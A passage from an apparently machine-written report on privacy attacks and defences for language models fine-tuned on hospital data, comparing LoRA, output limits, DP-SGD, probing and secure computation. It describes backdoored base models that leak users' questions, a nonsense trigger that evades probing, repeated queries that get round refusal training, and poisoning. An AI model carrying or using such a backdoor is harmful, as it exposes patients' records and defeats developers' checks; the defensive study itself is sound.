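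| Shows only the five most likely tokens | 2.8% | 44.8% |

With 4-bit QLoRA, the altered model leaked no more than an ordinary model does after full fine-tuning. It still leaked three times as much as an ordinary model given the same 4-bit training, and its AUC of 0.70 was well above chance. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting text, with a loss of 3.43 compared with 3.19. Rounding the finished model to 4 bits raised its loss to 3.58.

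These gains do not carry over to other attacks. When Zhang and colleagues' victims used LoRA, the best match with a real question stayed at 63% for a Qwen model and fell only from 82% to 72% for a Llama model. Rounding the finished models to 8 bits made no real difference. Al Mamun and colleagues' poisons also succeeded against adapters almost every time. Du and colleagues found that LoRA without DP memorised their secret code as completely as full fine-tuning did, which they note contradicts earlier work. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes LoRA as more private than full fine-tuning but warns that stronger attacks may defeat defences of this kind. A hospital that uses adapters for other reasons may gain some privacy, but it shouldn't rely on them for protection.

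Limiting what the tool displays also gives only partial protection. Showing only the five most likely tokens roughly halved the success of Wen and colleagues' attack. However, some services let users adjust the score of a chosen token, so an attacker can raise a hidden token into the top five and work out its original probability from the size of the increase. Hiding all probabilities weakened the poisoning attacks that Chaudhari and colleagues compared, but it has no effect on an attacker who reads secrets from the generated text. A limit on queries might slow that attacker, though Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

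### Training only on the answers

The least demanding defence against the question-stealing backdoor is to compute the loss only on the responses. In Zhang and colleagues' test, this lowered the average overlap between an answer and a real question from 30% to 5%.

The setting does not hide the diagnoses or protect any other secret that appears in the response, such as a patient's name repeated in a doctor's reply. It also rules out training on notes as continuous text, which some hospitals may want to do.

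### Cleaning the data and checking the source

Removing duplicates and wrong labels is the obvious defence against poisoned records. Wen and colleagues expect careful developers to catch mislabelled examples, and chose to attack the base model partly for that reason. Chen and colleagues make the same point about images. Developers often collect images without labels and have people label them later, so an attacker who controls only the images cannot choose a wrong label.

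Neither paper measured how many poisons a filter would catch, and Chen and colleagues left filtering to later work. Filters would probably miss some poisons, because neural phishing varies its sentences, and clean-label poisons look natural and carry the right label. A filter strict enough to remove everything unusual would also remove the notes of patients with rare diseases, which a diagnostic tool may need most. Deduplication is still worth doing, because in Noor and colleagues' tests the models output phone numbers far more readily once the numbers had appeared ten times in the data. A hospital that also uses DP-SGD has to use cleaning rules that assess each record independently of the others, or the privacy guarantee weakens.

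For base models, the equivalent precaution is to check the file's source and checksum, which takes almost no effort. Wen and colleagues also mention safetensors, a file format that stores weights without any code that could run when the model loads. It removes one older risk of downloading models but can't detect malicious weights. Neither measure helps against a dishonest model maker, the case Zhang and colleagues studied.

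### Probing for a backdoor

A suspicious developer could ask the model to repeat its training questions and check whether it does so unusually well. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after fine-tuning. A developer wouldn't know the attacker's exact instruction, so the researchers used a paraphrase of it.

| Model | Instruction in the test | Private questions recovered word for word |
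|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | Similar request in plain English | 4.6% |
| Backdoor with a plain-English trigger | The trigger itself | 39.6% |
| Backdoor with a plain-English trigger | Similar request | 26.7% |
| Backdoor with a nonsense trigger | The trigger itself | 35.9% |
| Backdoor with a nonsense trigger | Similar request | 6.2% |

The probe exposed the first backdoor because 26.7% is far above what a clean model returns. The attacker defeated the probe simply by replacing the instruction with "abc ijk xyz" followed by the opening word. The new backdoor worked almost as well as the first, and the developer's probe found hardly anything.

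Zhang and colleagues report that older defences against backdoors work no better. Some look for inputs that contain a trigger, but this trigger never appears in the hospital's data. Others blend the suspect weights with those of a clean model trained on the same material, but the victim has no such model. Methods that make a model unlearn a backdoor work only if the defender already knows the trigger. Further fine-tuning made the leak worse.

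Training the model to refuse harmful requests had a small effect. With 1,000 examples of refusals in the data, the Llama model declined 12% of extraction requests, up from 2%. The attacker got round this by asking 30 times instead of 10 and discarding the refusals.

### Noise before the text leaves the device

When a company hosts the model, the hospital may want to hide its notes from the company as well as from later users. *PrivTune* (2025) splits fine-tuning between the customer's device and the provider's servers. The device adds noise to the numbers that represent each token before sending them, accounting for the token's importance to the task so that the noise does less damage where precision matters.

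The noise satisfies a variant of differential privacy in which the protection depends on distance. Words with similar representations are hard to tell apart, while very different words are easier to distinguish. Against attacks that try to recover text from the representations, *PrivTune* reports a success rate of about 10%, with a 3.33% loss in performance. It also tested three attribute inference attacks. The protection and these tests concern a provider who sees data in transit, not a person who queries the finished model. Protecting a word's representation is also different from limiting the influence of a patient's whole record.

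### Secure computation with a dishonest partner

Secure multi-party computation is designed to let two hospitals train a model together without learning more than they would if each gave its data to a perfectly trusted outsider, who did the computation and returned only the result. Each hospital can still learn whatever the result reveals about the other's data.

The value of that promise depends on what is being computed. Tramèr and colleagues compare training a model with the problem that the methods were first designed to solve, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The answer is always one bit, whatever numbers they enter. A neural network has millions of weights, and how much it reveals about one hospital's patients depends on the data that both hospitals enter. The protocol does not stop a dishonest partner from adding poisoned data, because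 the trusted outsider would have trained on that data too.

The hospitals can fix this by running DP-SGD inside the protocol, which limits how much the finished weights can reveal about any one training record. They have to generate the noise jointly, because a partner that knew the noise could subtract it from the weights and undo the protection.

### Which defence answers which attacker

The table below shows how each defence performs against each kind of attacker. A bound limits every attack of that kind, provided ε is small enough for the limit to be meaningful, whereas a reduction applies only to the attacks that researchers tried.

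| Attacker | Prevented with a bound | Reduced in tests | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds poisons to learn whether one person is in the data | DP-SGD, with ε for add/remove | Capped loss; regularisation; early stopping; hidden probabilities | Label DP; checksums |
| Supplies half the data in joint training | DP-SGD inside the protocol, with noise neither side knows | None of the defences tried | Secure computation alone; a moderate cap on the loss |
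| Alters the base model to test membership | DP-SGD, if the base weights do not depend on the private records | LoRA; 4-bit weights; showing five tokens | Checksums, if the maker is dishonest |
| Hides an instruction in the base model that returns users' questions | DP-SGD, under the same condition | Loss on responses only | LoRA; 8-bit rounding; probing; refusal training |
| Knows a person is in the data and wants her label | DP-SGD, with ε for substitution; label DP, for the gain over a guess from her features | In split training, P3EFT and an earlier cut layer | Loss on responses only; secure computation |
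| Supplies the training code | Randomised labels, if the code never receives the true ones | None of the defences tried | DP-SGD run by the tampered code; standard membership tests |
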